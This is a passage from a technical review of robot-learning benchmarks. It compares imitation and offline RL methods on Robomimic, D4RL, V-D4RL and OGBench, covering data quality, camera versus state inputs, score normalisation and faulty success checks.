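| Transport, multi-human | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 10.7 |

BC-RNN did much better than plain BC on Transport (71.3 against 17.3 with proficient data). Its memory covers only ten steps, or half a second, but that is apparently enough to help. Like the controller in D4RL's mazes, people don't act on the current position alone, and a policy given only the current observation can't reproduce that behavior. Tool Hang is the exception, with BC ahead by ten points. Mandlekar and colleagues tuned the settings for human data on Square and Transport and deliberately not on Tool Hang, so BC-RNN's settings may have suited that task badly.

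With several demonstrators, the form of the policy's output matters as well as its memory. On the human data, both BC and BC-RNN output a mixture of five bell curves over possible actions, so the policy can follow one operator's way of moving instead of averaging several, which was the danger with D4RL's maze data. When Mandlekar and colleagues made BC-RNN output a single action instead, its success rate on the multi-human data fell from 78.0% to 58.0% on Square and from 65.3% to 27.3% on Transport. With the proficient data, the rate fell by only two points on each task.

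BCQ beat both cloning methods on machine data but did far worse than BC-RNN on human data. On multi-human Square, BCQ scored 14.0 and BC-RNN scored 78.0. CQL's results are weaker evidence for the same pattern, because it also failed on the machine data for Can. Its settings came mainly from tuning on the machine data for Lift, after it had done poorly on the harder human datasets.

The machine-generated data for Lift contain 225,000 steps and include many failures, while the proficient-human data contain roughly 9,600 steps. The main human datasets contain only successes, with a reward of 1 on completion and 0 before that. A critic can therefore distinguish a good demonstration from a mediocre one only by how soon the reward arrives. With the discount of 0.99 that Mandlekar and colleagues used for CQL, a reward 143 steps away is worth 0.24 and one 304 steps away is worth 0.05. The critic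 has to learn this difference from a few hundred successful demonstrations.

A follow-up experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues suggests that the critic is the cause. They gave the model that proposes BCQ's actions the same form and settings as BC's policy, so the remaining difference at test time was how the final action was chosen. BC sampled an action from its model at random, while BCQ used the critic to select one. With proficient data, using the critic instead of sampling at random reduced the success rate from 95.3% to 32.0% on Can and from 78.7% to 22.7% on Square.

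These results have influenced which data later papers use. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses only Robomimic's machine-generated data, because an earlier study found that cloning does well on human data and Decision Transformer does better on machine data. That choice is reasonable for a paper about low-quality data, but the paper's scores can't be expected to hold for human demonstrations.

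### Can-Paired: one success and one failure from every start

If the problem is that human datasets lack failures, adding some should help. Mandlekar and colleagues built a diagnostic dataset, Can-Paired, that includes them. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. The operator picked up the can in both, then placed it in the correct bin in one and tossed it out of the robot's workspace in the other.

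The two demonstrations are similar until the robot has grasped the can. After that, the data contain 100 continuations that place the can and 100 that throw it away. Cloning ignores rewards, so it should imitate both kinds equally and succeed about half the time. A method that uses rewards has all the information it needs, because only the continuations that place the can earn a reward of 1. Even simply deleting every demonstration without a reward would work, since that leaves 100 good ones, and BC-RNN scored 97.3 when trained on 100 of the proficient Can demonstrations.

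| | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | HBC | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can-Paired | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 | 70.7 | 75.3 |

BCQ and CQL were designed to learn from mixtures of good and bad behaviour, but both did worse than methods that couldn't tell the two apart. IRIS scored highest, but only about five points above BC-RNN and still more than 20 below what the filter should achieve. Mandlekar and colleagues took this as a hint that critics might work better with a memory of earlier steps.

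The cloning scores are above 50% partly because each is the best result among 40 checkpoints, with 50 rollouts per checkpoint. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 50% and the tests were independent, the best result would average about 65%.

### What worse demonstrations add

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained on each pair of operators separately (100 demonstrations) and on combinations of two pairs (200 demonstrations).

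| Training data | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN | Square, BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
| Okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Worse and okay | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 8.7 |
| Worse and better | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
| Okay and better | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 22.0 |

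The demonstrators' skill makes a large difference on Square. BC-RNN scored 66.0 with the better operators' demonstrations and 39.3 with the same number from the worse operators. On Can, BC-RNN's memory almost eliminated this difference in scores.

The effect of adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones depends on the method. On Square, BC dropped from 58.7 to 46.7 and BCQ from 32.0 to 15.3, but BC-RNN rose from 66.0 to 73.3. Adding the okay operators' demonstrations instead raised BC-RNN only slightly more, to 74.0. The benefit of the worse demonstrations may be fragile, since adding them slightly lowered BC-RNN's score on Square with camera images.

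The operators' skill labels do not always predict how well a policy trained on their data will perform. On Transport, with 50 demonstrations from each pairing, BC-RNN scored 18.7 with data from two better operators and 22.7 with data from one better and one worse operator.

Guo and colleagues measured the value of the worse demonstrations more precisely, training 768 BC-RNN policies on Square alone with between 12 and 100 demonstrations each. They worked out how many worse demonstrations it takes to reach the same success rate as a given number of better ones. On Square the ratio was 1.55, so 62 worse demonstrations do the work of 40 better ones. (Their replication of some of the 2021 BC-RNN scores on Square and Can came within seven points, even though they used a newer version of the simulator, and robomimic's documentation warns that results on newer versions may not match exactly.)

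Much of that disadvantage comes from the time limit. Thirteen of the 100 worse demonstrations on Square last longer than the 25 seconds a policy gets, so a policy that reproduced them perfectly would fail. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Policies trained on all 100 worse demonstrations improved from 35% to 52%, while those trained on the better ones improved only from 55% to 57%. The policies trained on worse demonstrations of Square were therefore mostly slower rather than less capable. On Can, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the worse demonstrations there seem to make policies less reliable as well as slower.

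Mixing operators makes their demonstrations less useful than they would be separately. If every demonstration kept its separate value, a set of 50 better and 50 worse demonstrations on Square would be equivalent to 50 + 50/1.55, or about 82 better ones. Guo and colleagues found that it was equivalent to about 73. The loss was much the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. It also remained when they sampled all demonstrations equally, instead of sampling long ones more often as the training procedure normally does. One explanation that fits is that operators who work at different speeds take different actions in nearly the same situation, which gives the policy contradictory examples.

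Whether worse demonstrations help therefore depends on the alternative. If a team already has 40 better demonstrations, adding 40 worse ones helps about as much as adding 18 better ones. If a team can record only 100 demonstrations in total, a mixture can be a poor choice. With the 100-second limit, policies trained on the half-and-half set succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on worse demonstrations alone.

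### How many demonstrations a task needs

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained BC-RNN on 20% and 50% of each human dataset. These fractions correspond to 40 and 100 demonstrations for the proficient data, and 60 and 150 for the multi-human data. (In every case they held back a tenth of the demonstrations for validation.)

| Dataset | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, proficient | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
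| Can, proficient | 76.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Square, proficient | 38.7 | 67.3 | 84.0 |
| Transport, proficient | 6.7 | 44.0 | 71.3 |
| Lift, multi-human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Can, multi-human | 79.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Square, multi-human | 32.0 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Transport, multi-human | 7.3 | 33.3 | 65.3 |

Forty demonstrations are nearly enough for Lift and 100 for Can, so good imitation methods score about the same when trained on the full datasets for these two tasks. On Square and Transport, success rates were still rising at the full dataset size. Going from 100 to 200 proficient demonstrations raised the success rate on Transport by 27 percentage points.

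Quantity does not easily make up for skill and consistency. On Square, 100 demonstrations from the proficient operator gave better results than 150 from the mixed group (67.3 against 60.7), and 200 gave better results than the mixed group's full 300 (84.0 against 78.0). The proficient data come from one person, so these comparisons can't separate the benefit of skill from the benefit of a single style. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that style matters too. With 40 demonstrations on Square, policies trained on data from either of the two better operators did better on average than policies trained on data from both.

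### Whether offline RL has caught up since

On the multi-human data for Lift, Can and Square, BCQ and CQL trailed imitation, but the best recent offline RL methods slightly outperform it. Three 2026 papers report this advantage, but none includes Transport. All three use camera images, so their scores are not directly comparable with those above.

The policies in the three methods output a short sequence of actions at once, called a chunk, and the critics evaluate each chunk as a whole. This gives the behaviour some continuity from one step to the next, which BCQ and CQL lacked.

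- *SERNF* (2026) first trains a policy by imitation and then improves it with offline RL.
- Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RoMAN-Flow*, also begin with imitation. They then use a variant of IQL to make the recorded chunks with high estimated values more likely, so the critic never has to judge an unrecorded one.
- Park and Levine (2026), in *MAC-v2*, train a model to predict the consequences of each chunk and use it to estimate values over long imagined rollouts. A critic then picks among chunks that an imitation policy suggests.

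| Method | Lift, imitation → offline RL | Can, imitation → offline RL | Square, imitation → offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERNF | 79 → 91 | 96 → 96 | 61 → 68 |
| RoMAN-Flow | 100 → 100 | 97 → 96 | 80 → 85 |
| MAC-v2 | 100 → 100 | 97 → 95 | 68 → 72 |

Only Square leaves much room for improvement in all three comparisons, and the gains there are four to seven points. MAC-v2's gain could easily be due to chance, because Park and Levine ran 15 rollouts for each of four seeds, and the imitation policy's success rate had a spread of 21 points between seeds. They describe MAC-v2 as the only RL method in their comparison to match or beat cloning on all three tasks, counting its 95 on Can as a match for cloning's 97. QC, an earlier method that also uses a critic to choose among an imitation policy's chunks, scored 55 on Square, so choosing with a critic can still lower the success rate.

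The gain for RoMAN-Flow is more convincing because each score is based on 400 rollouts. But the size of the network mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' largest policy network scored 85, while three smaller versions scored 77 or 78.

Failed attempts, which should have made Can-Paired easy, have also proved useful for training without a critic. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) starts with 40 multi-human demonstrations per task, half from the most skilled operators and half from the least, and adds 150 failed rollouts from trained policies. Its method, NEEDLE, looks for places where a short series of new actions could connect one recorded moment to another, such as a moment in a failed run to one in a successful run. One model proposes the actions, and another predicts whether they would reach the second moment. A Diffusion Policy then learns by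 imitation from the accepted connections and the original demonstrations.

NEEDLE's success rate averaged 8.4 points higher than that of a Diffusion Policy trained on the 40 demonstrations alone. It also beat methods that used a critic to reweight the data or to choose among actions. Adding the connections from failed runs to the other connections gained 6 points on Square, where the policy reached 47.2%, and 7.6 points on Transport, where it reached 53.2%. This was a good part of the improvement on the harder tasks. When Ren and colleagues used the same number of connections without having the second model check them, success on Transport fell to 20.4%.

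## Exact positions or camera images

All of the 2021 Robomimic results above rely on exact object positions. Mandlekar and colleagues also recorded camera images during the same demonstrations and trained most of their methods again on those images. The demonstrations, the task and the success test are the same, so comparing the two sets of results shows how much a score depends on whether the policy receives object positions or images.

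### What the policy receives

Both versions include the nine numbers per arm for the hand and fingers, which a physical robot can calculate from its joint sensors.

The low-dimensional version adds the numbers that describe the objects. Lift has ten of these numbers, which cover the cube's position, its orientation and its position relative to the hand. Tool Hang has 44. The base, the hook and the wrench have 14 each, and the last two are yes-or-no entries for whether the frame is assembled and whether the tool is hanging on it.

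A simulator has the exact positions of objects because it needs them to calculate the physics. A physical robot would need a separate system to estimate them from cameras or markers, because an object such as a drinks can has no position sensor. Those estimates would contain errors that the simulator's positions don't.

The image version replaces the object list with pictures from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. Transport has two of each, one pair per arm. The pictures are 84 by 84 pixels, or 240 by 240 for Tool Hang, which needs more precision. On Lift, this increases the policy's input from 19 numbers to more than 42,000. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, reduces each picture to a short vector, and the rest of the policy receives these vectors and the nine hand numbers.

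### The same methods on both inputs

Each cell gives the success rate with exact positions, then with images. As before, these are the best checkpoints, averaged over three seeds.

| Dataset | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, proficient | 95.3 → 97.3 | 100.0 → 98.0 | 88.7 → 86.7 |
| Square, proficient | 78.7 → 62.0 | 84.0 → 82.0 | 50.0 → 41.3 |
| Transport, proficient | 17.3 → 55.3 | 71.3 → 72.0 | 7.3 → 0.7 |
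| Tool Hang, proficient | 29.3 → 20.0 | 19.3 → 67.3 | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| Can, multi-human | 86.0 → 85.3 | 100.0 → 96.0 | 62.7 → 77.3 |
| Square, multi-human | 52.7 → 46.0 | 78.0 → 76.7 | 14.0 → 17.3 |
| Transport, multi-human | 11.3 → 18.7 | 65.3 → 42.0 | 2.6 → 0.0 |

Switching BC-RNN from exact positions to images makes little difference on most datasets. Its score falls by two points on Square with proficient data and does not change on Transport. Mandlekar and colleagues found this encouraging for robots that must rely on cameras alone.

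Multi-human Transport is the clearest exception: the score drops from 65.3 with exact positions to 42.0 with images. The mixture of operators seems to be the problem. BC-RNN scored 39.3 from images with only the 50 demonstrations that the two better operators recorded together, so the other 250 added just 2.7 points. With exact positions, adding the same 250 raised the score from 18.7 to 65.3.

On Tool Hang, by contrast, BC-RNN did much better with images, succeeding in 67.3% of rollouts compared with 19.3% with exact positions. The score with exact positions is therefore not an upper limit here, even though a policy using images also has to find the objects. The ranking of methods also reverses, with BC ahead of BC-RNN by ten points with exact positions but behind it by 47 with images.

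It isn't clear why the image policies did 48 points better on Tool Hang. Their recurrent networks were also larger, with 1,000 units instead of 400, and trained for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000. When Mandlekar and colleagues cut the image networks to 400 units on Square and Transport, success fell by 7 to 19 points. Network size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, though they did not repeat the experiment on Tool Hang. The wrist camera may also help, since it shows the space between the fingers, where the robot has to line up the hook. Or 200 demonstrations may be too few for a policy to learn which of the 44 numbers describing the objects matter at each stage.

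CQL's success rate on proficient Lift fell from 92.7% with exact positions to 52.0% with images, but this drop is weak evidence that the images themselves were the problem. Graphics card memory limited Mandlekar and colleagues to eight examples per training step with images, compared with 1,024 with exact positions. When they cut that number to 100 in a separate test with exact positions, the average success rate fell to 60.7%. They left HBC and IRIS out of the image experiments because both methods have to predict a future observation, which is much harder when the observation is a picture.

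### Small changes to the input

Mandlekar and colleagues then added and removed individual inputs, using BC-RNN throughout.

| Input | Square, proficient | Transport, proficient | Square, multi-human | Transport, multi-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 84.0 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| with hand and finger velocities | 42.7 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| with joint positions and velocities | 39.3 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
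| Images | 82.0 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 42.0 |
| with hand and finger velocities | 64.7 | 64.7 | 46.7 | 10.0 |
| with joint positions and velocities | 58.0 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 16.7 |
| without random shifts | 43.3 | 46.7 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| without the wrist camera | 74.7 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 28.7 |

Adding the velocities halves the success rate on Square, even though they are accurate and amount to only eight extra numbers per arm. Replacing the exact object positions with images lowers the success rate by two points on the same dataset.

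Mandlekar and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the policy learns patterns that hold in the demonstrations but don't help with the task. Velocity is easy to overfit to because a hand that is moving left in a recording usually keeps moving left, so a policy can predict most recorded actions well by continuing the current motion. In a rollout, doing so would carry the hand past the nut. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why accurate information hurts performance so much.

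The random shifts help prevent a similar problem. During training, the policy sees a slightly different crop of each picture every time, so it can't tie an action to the exact pixel where something appeared. Without the shifts, success on proficient Square falls from 82.0% to 43.3%. Removing the wrist camera has the largest effect on Transport, where success drops from 72.0% to 41.3%.

Image results are also more sensitive to training settings, and they depend on the choice of vision network. On Square, replacing the ResNet-18 with a much shallower network reduced the image policy's success rate to 50.0%. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, cut the image policy's success rate to 41.3% but slightly raised the low-dimensional policy's, to 86.0%.

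Two papers that both report "Robomimic Square" have run different tests if their policies received different inputs, and inputs can differ even when both papers label them "image". Wang and colleagues' offline RL method scored 85 on multi-human Square, using the same two views at 84 by 84 pixels as the 2021 study. But their policy didn't receive the nine hand numbers, and its vision networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because of at least these two differences, the gap between their 85 and BC-RNN's 76.7 from 2021 can't be attributed to the methods alone.

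### D4RL with pictures

D4RL hardly raises the question, since nearly all its tasks supply state vectors. The exception is CARLA, with its 48 by 48 driving images.

*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) introduced V-D4RL, an image-based counterpart to D4RL. Its simulated robots are a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a humanoid with 21 joints. The datasets follow D4RL's five grades, from random to expert. To make them, Lu and colleagues trained agents on exact states, as Fu and colleagues had, then saved rendered images of the agents' runs in place of the states. Most datasets have 100,000 steps, often a tenth of the D4RL equivalent, because images take up more memory. Scores are also scaled differently, with 100 as the maximum possible return rather than an expert's.

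The paper compares several methods, including two that it adapts from online algorithms for images. DrQ+BC applies the objective of TD3+BC to images. Offline DV2 is model-based. It learns to predict how a compressed version of the image will change, trains a policy on short imagined runs, and lowers the reward wherever the predictions of seven copies of the model differ.

| Dataset | Offline DV2 | DrQ+BC | CQL | BC | Average return in the data |
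|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker, random | 28.7 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| walker, medium-replay | 56.5 | 28.7 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| walker, medium-expert | 43.9 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 47.7 | 70.4 |
| walker, expert | 4.8 | 68.4 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| cheetah, medium-replay | 61.6 | 44.8 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| cheetah, medium-expert | 10.4 | 50.6 | 20.9 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| cheetah, expert | 10.9 | 34.5 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 89.1 |
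| humanoid, expert | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 85.8 |

No method was best on every dataset. Offline DV2 did best on poor but varied data, BC on expert data, and DrQ+BC on the walker's medium and medium-expert data. No method worked on the humanoid, where even BC scored only 6.1 when copying an expert that averaged 85.8.

Some of this comes from the small datasets rather than the images. With five times as much data, BC's score on cheetah-expert rose from 67.4 to 87.8, close to the expert's. On the cheetah's medium-expert data, the extra data reversed the order of the two leading methods, with DrQ+BC rising from 50.6 to 79.1 and BC only from 57.5 to 69.6.

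With camera images, the choice of demonstrator matters in a way that it doesn't with state vectors. When Lu and colleagues recorded an agent that had learned from images, the tasks became significantly easier for every method. They suggest that such an agent may favour movements that hide fewer parts of the body from the camera.

V-D4RL also tests how policies handle changes in a scene's appearance that would leave a state vector unchanged. Lu and colleagues added distractors, such as changed backgrounds and colours, at three levels of severity. They trained policies on mixtures of plain and altered images, then tested them on the plain scene, the alteration used in training and a new alteration.

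DrQ+BC performed well only on scenes like those in its training data. With half of its cheetah data altered at the mildest level, it scored 72.3 on the plain scene, 82.2 on the alteration it had trained on and 8.5 on a new one. Offline DV2 kept more of its performance. Trained only on plain pictures of the walker, it scored 28.7 on the plain scene, 20.0 on a new mild alteration and 10.7 at the highest level. These results come from different robots and different grades of data, and Offline DV2 started from a much lower score, so they are weak evidence that model-based methods are more robust in general. Lu and colleagues did find a plausible reason why they might be. Pictures reconstructed from the model's internal state often showed the robot in the right pose against the wrong background.

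Camera images can also contain information that a standard state vector lacks, such as the length of a robot's legs. Lu and colleagues trained DrQ+BC on walkers with four different leg lengths. It scored 91.4 on unseen lengths between those four, about the same as on the training lengths (90.8), but only 65.1 on lengths outside the training range.

### Whether rankings carry over

In Robomimic, the methods rank in mostly the same order with camera images as with exact positions. With images, BC-RNN matches or beats BC on every human dataset, and BCQ never beats BC. With exact positions, BC-RNN also matches or beats BC on every human dataset except Tool Hang. The margins are less stable. BC-RNN's lead over BC on the proficient-human Transport dataset shrinks from 54 points with exact positions to 17 with images, so the exact-position result alone overstates how much that task depends on memory.

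*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) reports another case where the ranking of methods is the same for states and images. Its method beats FQL, a recent offline RL algorithm, on both the state and image tasks of OGBench, a newer suite that offers many tasks in both forms.

CQL beat BC on many of D4RL's state-based tasks, but *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that BC generally does better than CQL on the image-based V-D4RL. In Lu and colleagues' results, BC scores higher than CQL on 11 of the 15 V-D4RL datasets. ReBRAC only slightly outperforms BC on V-D4RL, even when tuned separately for each dataset. The two suites also differ in their robots and amount of data, so the use of images may not fully explain the different results.

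An OGBench task in which a robot arm moves two cubes offers a closer match. With exact states, *Flow Q-Learning* (2025), the paper that introduced FQL, reports success rates of 40% for FQL, 6% for ReBRAC and 0% for IQL. On the image version, Park and Levine report 5% for FQL, 4% for ReBRAC and 13% for IQL, which moves IQL from last place to first, ahead of FQL. The state figures are for a single goal and the image figures are averages over five, which could explain some of the change but is unlikely to explain all of it.

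Results don't carry over reliably from one image benchmark to another either. Offline DV2, the best method on V-D4RL's varied data, scored between 0 and 4 on each of the five groups of OGBench image tasks in Park and Levine's comparison. Their own method, MAC-v2, led four of those groups, with scores as high as 95. But on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of V-D4RL's robots, MAC-v2 scored 31, behind Offline DV2 (44) and FQL (53).

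Model-based methods that work on exact states may need to be redesigned for images. Long imagined rollouts had worked well with exact states. With images, the method has to learn both a compressed description of the scene and how that description changes, and errors in either build up with every prediction. Earlier image methods therefore used rollouts of only about five steps, and when Lu and colleagues extended Offline DV2 from 5 steps to 15, its average score fell by 16%. Park and Levine reached more than 100 steps by predicting the result of a whole chunk of actions at once. With chunks of ten, for example, 100 steps take only ten predictions. They also stopped training the model to reproduce the picture, so it no longer had to encode details irrelevant to control.

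There is little evidence on rankings because image experiments take a lot of computing. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) tests its method on 50 state tasks from OGBench but only five image tasks. The *Flow Q-Learning* experiments test only five methods on images, all of which had done well on states, so a method that does poorly with states but well with images would have been left out. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses on each image task the hyperparameters that worked best on its state version, and runs four seeds instead of eight. This saves a great deal of computing, but reusing hyperparameters is risky. In Robomimic's learning-rate experiment, a setting that was slightly better than the default with exact positions halved the success rate with images.

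## How rollouts become a score

Each D4RL rollout produces a return, but returns on different tasks are not comparable. An expert's return is about 12,000 on HalfCheetah and about 3,200 on Hopper, while the maximum on AntMaze is 1. D4RL therefore converts every return to a common scale. Robomimic counts successful rollouts, so its scores need no conversion, but they depend on the simulator's definition of success.

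### D4RL's formula

For a policy with an average return of $R$, the normalised score is

$$100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average return over 100 rollouts of an agent that picks every action uniformly at random, and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the average return of a reference expert for that task.

On halfcheetah-medium, CQL's average return was 5232.1. The expert's is 12135.0 and the random agent's is about −280, since moving backwards costs reward. The score is therefore

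$$100 \times \frac{5232.1 + 280}{12135.0 + 280} = 100 \times \frac{5512.1}{12415} = 44.4$$

CQL's policy achieved a return 44% of the way from a random agent's to an expert's. On this task, each percentage point equals about 124 units of return.

Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. Offline SAC averaged −808.6 on the same dataset, which is worse than acting at random and gives a score of −4.3. BC scored 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert dataset. Copying a "random" dataset doesn't necessarily give a score of 0, because the data come from a network with random initial weights rather than from uniformly random actions. BC scored 9.8 on Hopper's random dataset.

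The two reference returns are fixed numbers, so changing the simulator can change a policy's score even if the policy stays the same. When the robomimic team ran BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL on the locomotion tasks, most results matched Fujimoto and Gu's, but a handful on HalfCheetah did not. The team suspects that its newer version of the software connecting Python to MuJoCo caused the differences.

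### What a score of 100 means

The formula is the same throughout, but what counts as the expert varies. The last column below shows how much raw score one normalised point represents on an example task, calculated from the raw and normalised results in the D4RL paper.

| Domain | What earns a score of 100 | What one point is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | The return of an agent trained online with SAC | 124 units of return on HalfCheetah, 33 on Hopper |
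| Adroit | The return of a policy cloned from human demonstrations and then improved by online RL | 131 units of return on the hammer task |
| Maze2D | The return of the hand-written controller that made the data | 1.4 time steps near the goal in the smallest maze |
| Flow | The return of the hand-written controller that made the data | 2.1 units of return on the merge road |
| AntMaze | An estimate of the maximum: reaching the goal every time | One rollout in 100 |
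| FrankaKitchen | An estimate of the maximum: all four subtasks every time | 0.04 subtasks per rollout |
| CARLA | An estimate of the maximum | About 10 units of return on the lane task |

Two nearly identical scores can describe very different behaviour. CQL scored 44.4 on halfcheetah-medium and 43.8 on kitchen-complete. The halfcheetah score means that the robot collected less than half of an expert's return. In FrankaKitchen, each finished subtask is worth 25 points, so 43.8 means that the arm finished 1.75 of the four subtasks on average. The score doesn't show whether the policy finished one or two subtasks every time, or all four in 44% of rollouts and none in the rest. In AntMaze, a score of 44 would mean a success rate of 44%.

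The reference scores also differ in how hard they are to reach. On Adroit's hammer task, BC scored 125.6 by imitating the expert dataset, so even imitation can exceed 100. On CARLA's lane task, the best offline score was 31.8, and the results don't show whether any policy could reach 100.

Scores in Flow can be high because the reference is weak. On the merge road, a random agent gets a raw return of about 119 and the hand-written controller about 330. AlgaeDICE got 533.9 with data from the driver model, which gave it a score of 196.4. The controller only imitates ordinary human driving, so this score does not mean twice an expert's performance. Even BC scored 114.1 by copying the controller. The same kind of reference was much harder to match on the ring road, where no offline method scored above 76.2 with the driver model's data.

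### Averages across domains

Fu and colleagues also plot each method's average score over all the tasks. In that average, a rise of 10 percentage points in how often the ant reaches its goal counts the same as 1,240 more units of return on HalfCheetah, or an average of 0.4 more kitchen subtasks completed. These equivalences are an unplanned result of which expert was used to define a score of 100 in each domain.

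AlgaeDICE shows how far this can distort the result. Its scores average about 6.6 over the 42 datasets, and 4.7 of those points come from the merge-road result alone. Without the four Flow datasets, its average is −0.6, slightly worse than acting at random. It scored no higher than 1.2 on any of the 12 locomotion datasets in the comparison.

Later papers mostly leave Flow out, which removes this distortion. An average over AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and the locomotion tasks still combines success rates, counts of subtasks and fractions of a trained agent's return. A plain average over datasets also gives Adroit four times the weight of FrankaKitchen, because the original suite has 12 Adroit datasets and three FrankaKitchen datasets. Averages within a domain are easier to interpret, since the scores at least share the same type of reference.

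### An inconsistency in the original results

The D4RL paper gives both normalised scores and raw returns, so readers can check one against the other. Two of the normalised scores for CQL appear to be swapped.

| Dataset | CQL's raw return | Score recomputed from the raw return | Score in the normalised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 2557.3 | 79.2 | 58.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 2664.2 | 58.0 | 79.2 |

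The recomputation uses expert returns of 3234.3 for Hopper and 4592.3 for Walker2d, and random returns of about −20 and 2, which follow from the other methods' entries. The match is too exact to be a coincidence, but the paper alone doesn't show which table is right.

The difference affects how CQL compares with other methods. On hopper-medium, CQL leads the next-best offline method by either 3.5 or 25 points, and on walker2d-medium it ranks either second or fourth. The medium-replay results appear to contain another mistake, because CQL has the same raw return, 1227.3, for both robots. That return matches Walker2d's score of 26.7, but on Hopper it would give 38.3 rather than the printed 48.6. These entries in CQL's 2020 results may therefore be unreliable as baselines.

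### A different "expert" in JumpStart

In the JumpStart study, Omi and colleagues use the same formula without the factor of 100, but they treat whatever produced the dataset as the expert, so $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the average return of the recorded trajectories. They wanted one procedure for all their tasks, and Minari supplies reference returns only for datasets imported from D4RL.

This changes what a score means. Suppose that the recordings in a medium-quality HalfCheetah dataset have an average return of 4,700. A policy with CQL's return of 5232.1 would then score

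$$\frac{5232.1 + 280}{4700 + 280} = 1.11$$

or 111 on a scale of 100, compared with 44.4 under D4RL's fixed reference. If the dataset came from an agent with a return of 12,135, the same policy would score 0.44. JumpStart's scale shows how much a method improved on its data, whereas D4RL's shows how good the resulting policy is.

Both are reasonable measures, but their scores can't be compared in the same table. JumpStart's scale also becomes unstable when the data are hardly better than random, because the denominator is close to zero. Omi and colleagues exclude datasets with almost no reward from their analyses. Matching the "expert" may also be no great achievement if whoever made the recordings was pursuing another goal.

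### What a success rate counts

A few lines of code score each Robomimic rollout 1 if it meets the task's success condition and 0 if it doesn't. The tasks run in robosuite, a simulation framework for robot arms. Its documentation gives the conditions for three of them: the cube is lifted (Lift), the can is in the correct bin (Can), and the nut is around its peg (Square). The code checks these conditions using the simulator's exact state, so the score doesn't depend on a person's judgement or on a camera.

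Robomimic's results give no partial credit, although robosuite can award it. On Square, robosuite's partial-credit reward gives up to 0.1 for reaching towards the nut, 0.35 for grasping it, up to 0.5 for lifting it and up to 0.7 for bringing it close to the peg. A robot that carries the nut to the peg but fails to fit it would earn up to 0.7 under this scheme, but in Robomimic's results it gets 0, the same as a robot that never moves. Mandlekar and colleagues used partial credit to train the agents that produced the machine-generated datasets, since online agents need some guidance towards the goal.

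In Robomimic, speed doesn't affect a rollout's score as long as the robot finishes in time. Proficient demonstrations of Lift average 48 steps, and a policy has 400, so one that takes eight times as long as the operator still gets the full score. The limit is tighter on the harder tasks, at 3.4 times the length of an average proficient demonstration on Can, 2.6 times on Square, and only about 1.5 times on Transport and Tool Hang. A policy that drops the wrench on Tool Hang has little time for another attempt, so the low scores there may partly reflect the time limit.

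The limits are also longer for policies trained on multi-human data. BC-RNN scored 65.3 on multi-human Transport and 71.3 on proficient Transport, but the scores aren't directly comparable because it had 20 seconds more per rollout in the multi-human test. The gap would probably be larger if the limits were equal. The example settings in robomimic's *Logging and Viewing Training Results* use 400 steps, so anyone who keeps them for multi-human Square gives the policy five seconds less than it had in 2021.

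In the same example settings, a rollout stops as soon as the check returns success, so the score doesn't show whether the cube would have slipped from the fingers a moment later. It also doesn't show whether the arm hit the table on the way or threw the can into the bin. Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledge that safety matters for real robots, but leave it and resistance to disturbances to future work.

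### How often success checks are wrong

Whoever writes a success check usually tests it on demonstrations that do the task properly. A trained policy may stop halfway or finish in an unexpected way, and the check may then give the wrong result. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 142 tasks from three newer manipulation benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo.

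Their audit works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the task's written instruction and the code of its check. It describes separately what the instruction requires and what the code tests.
2. It proposes up to four situations per task in which the two would disagree, and predicts what the check will return.
3. It writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the original check on it.
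4. A second model looks at pictures of the scene from several angles, without seeing the code, and judges whether the robot did what the instruction asked.

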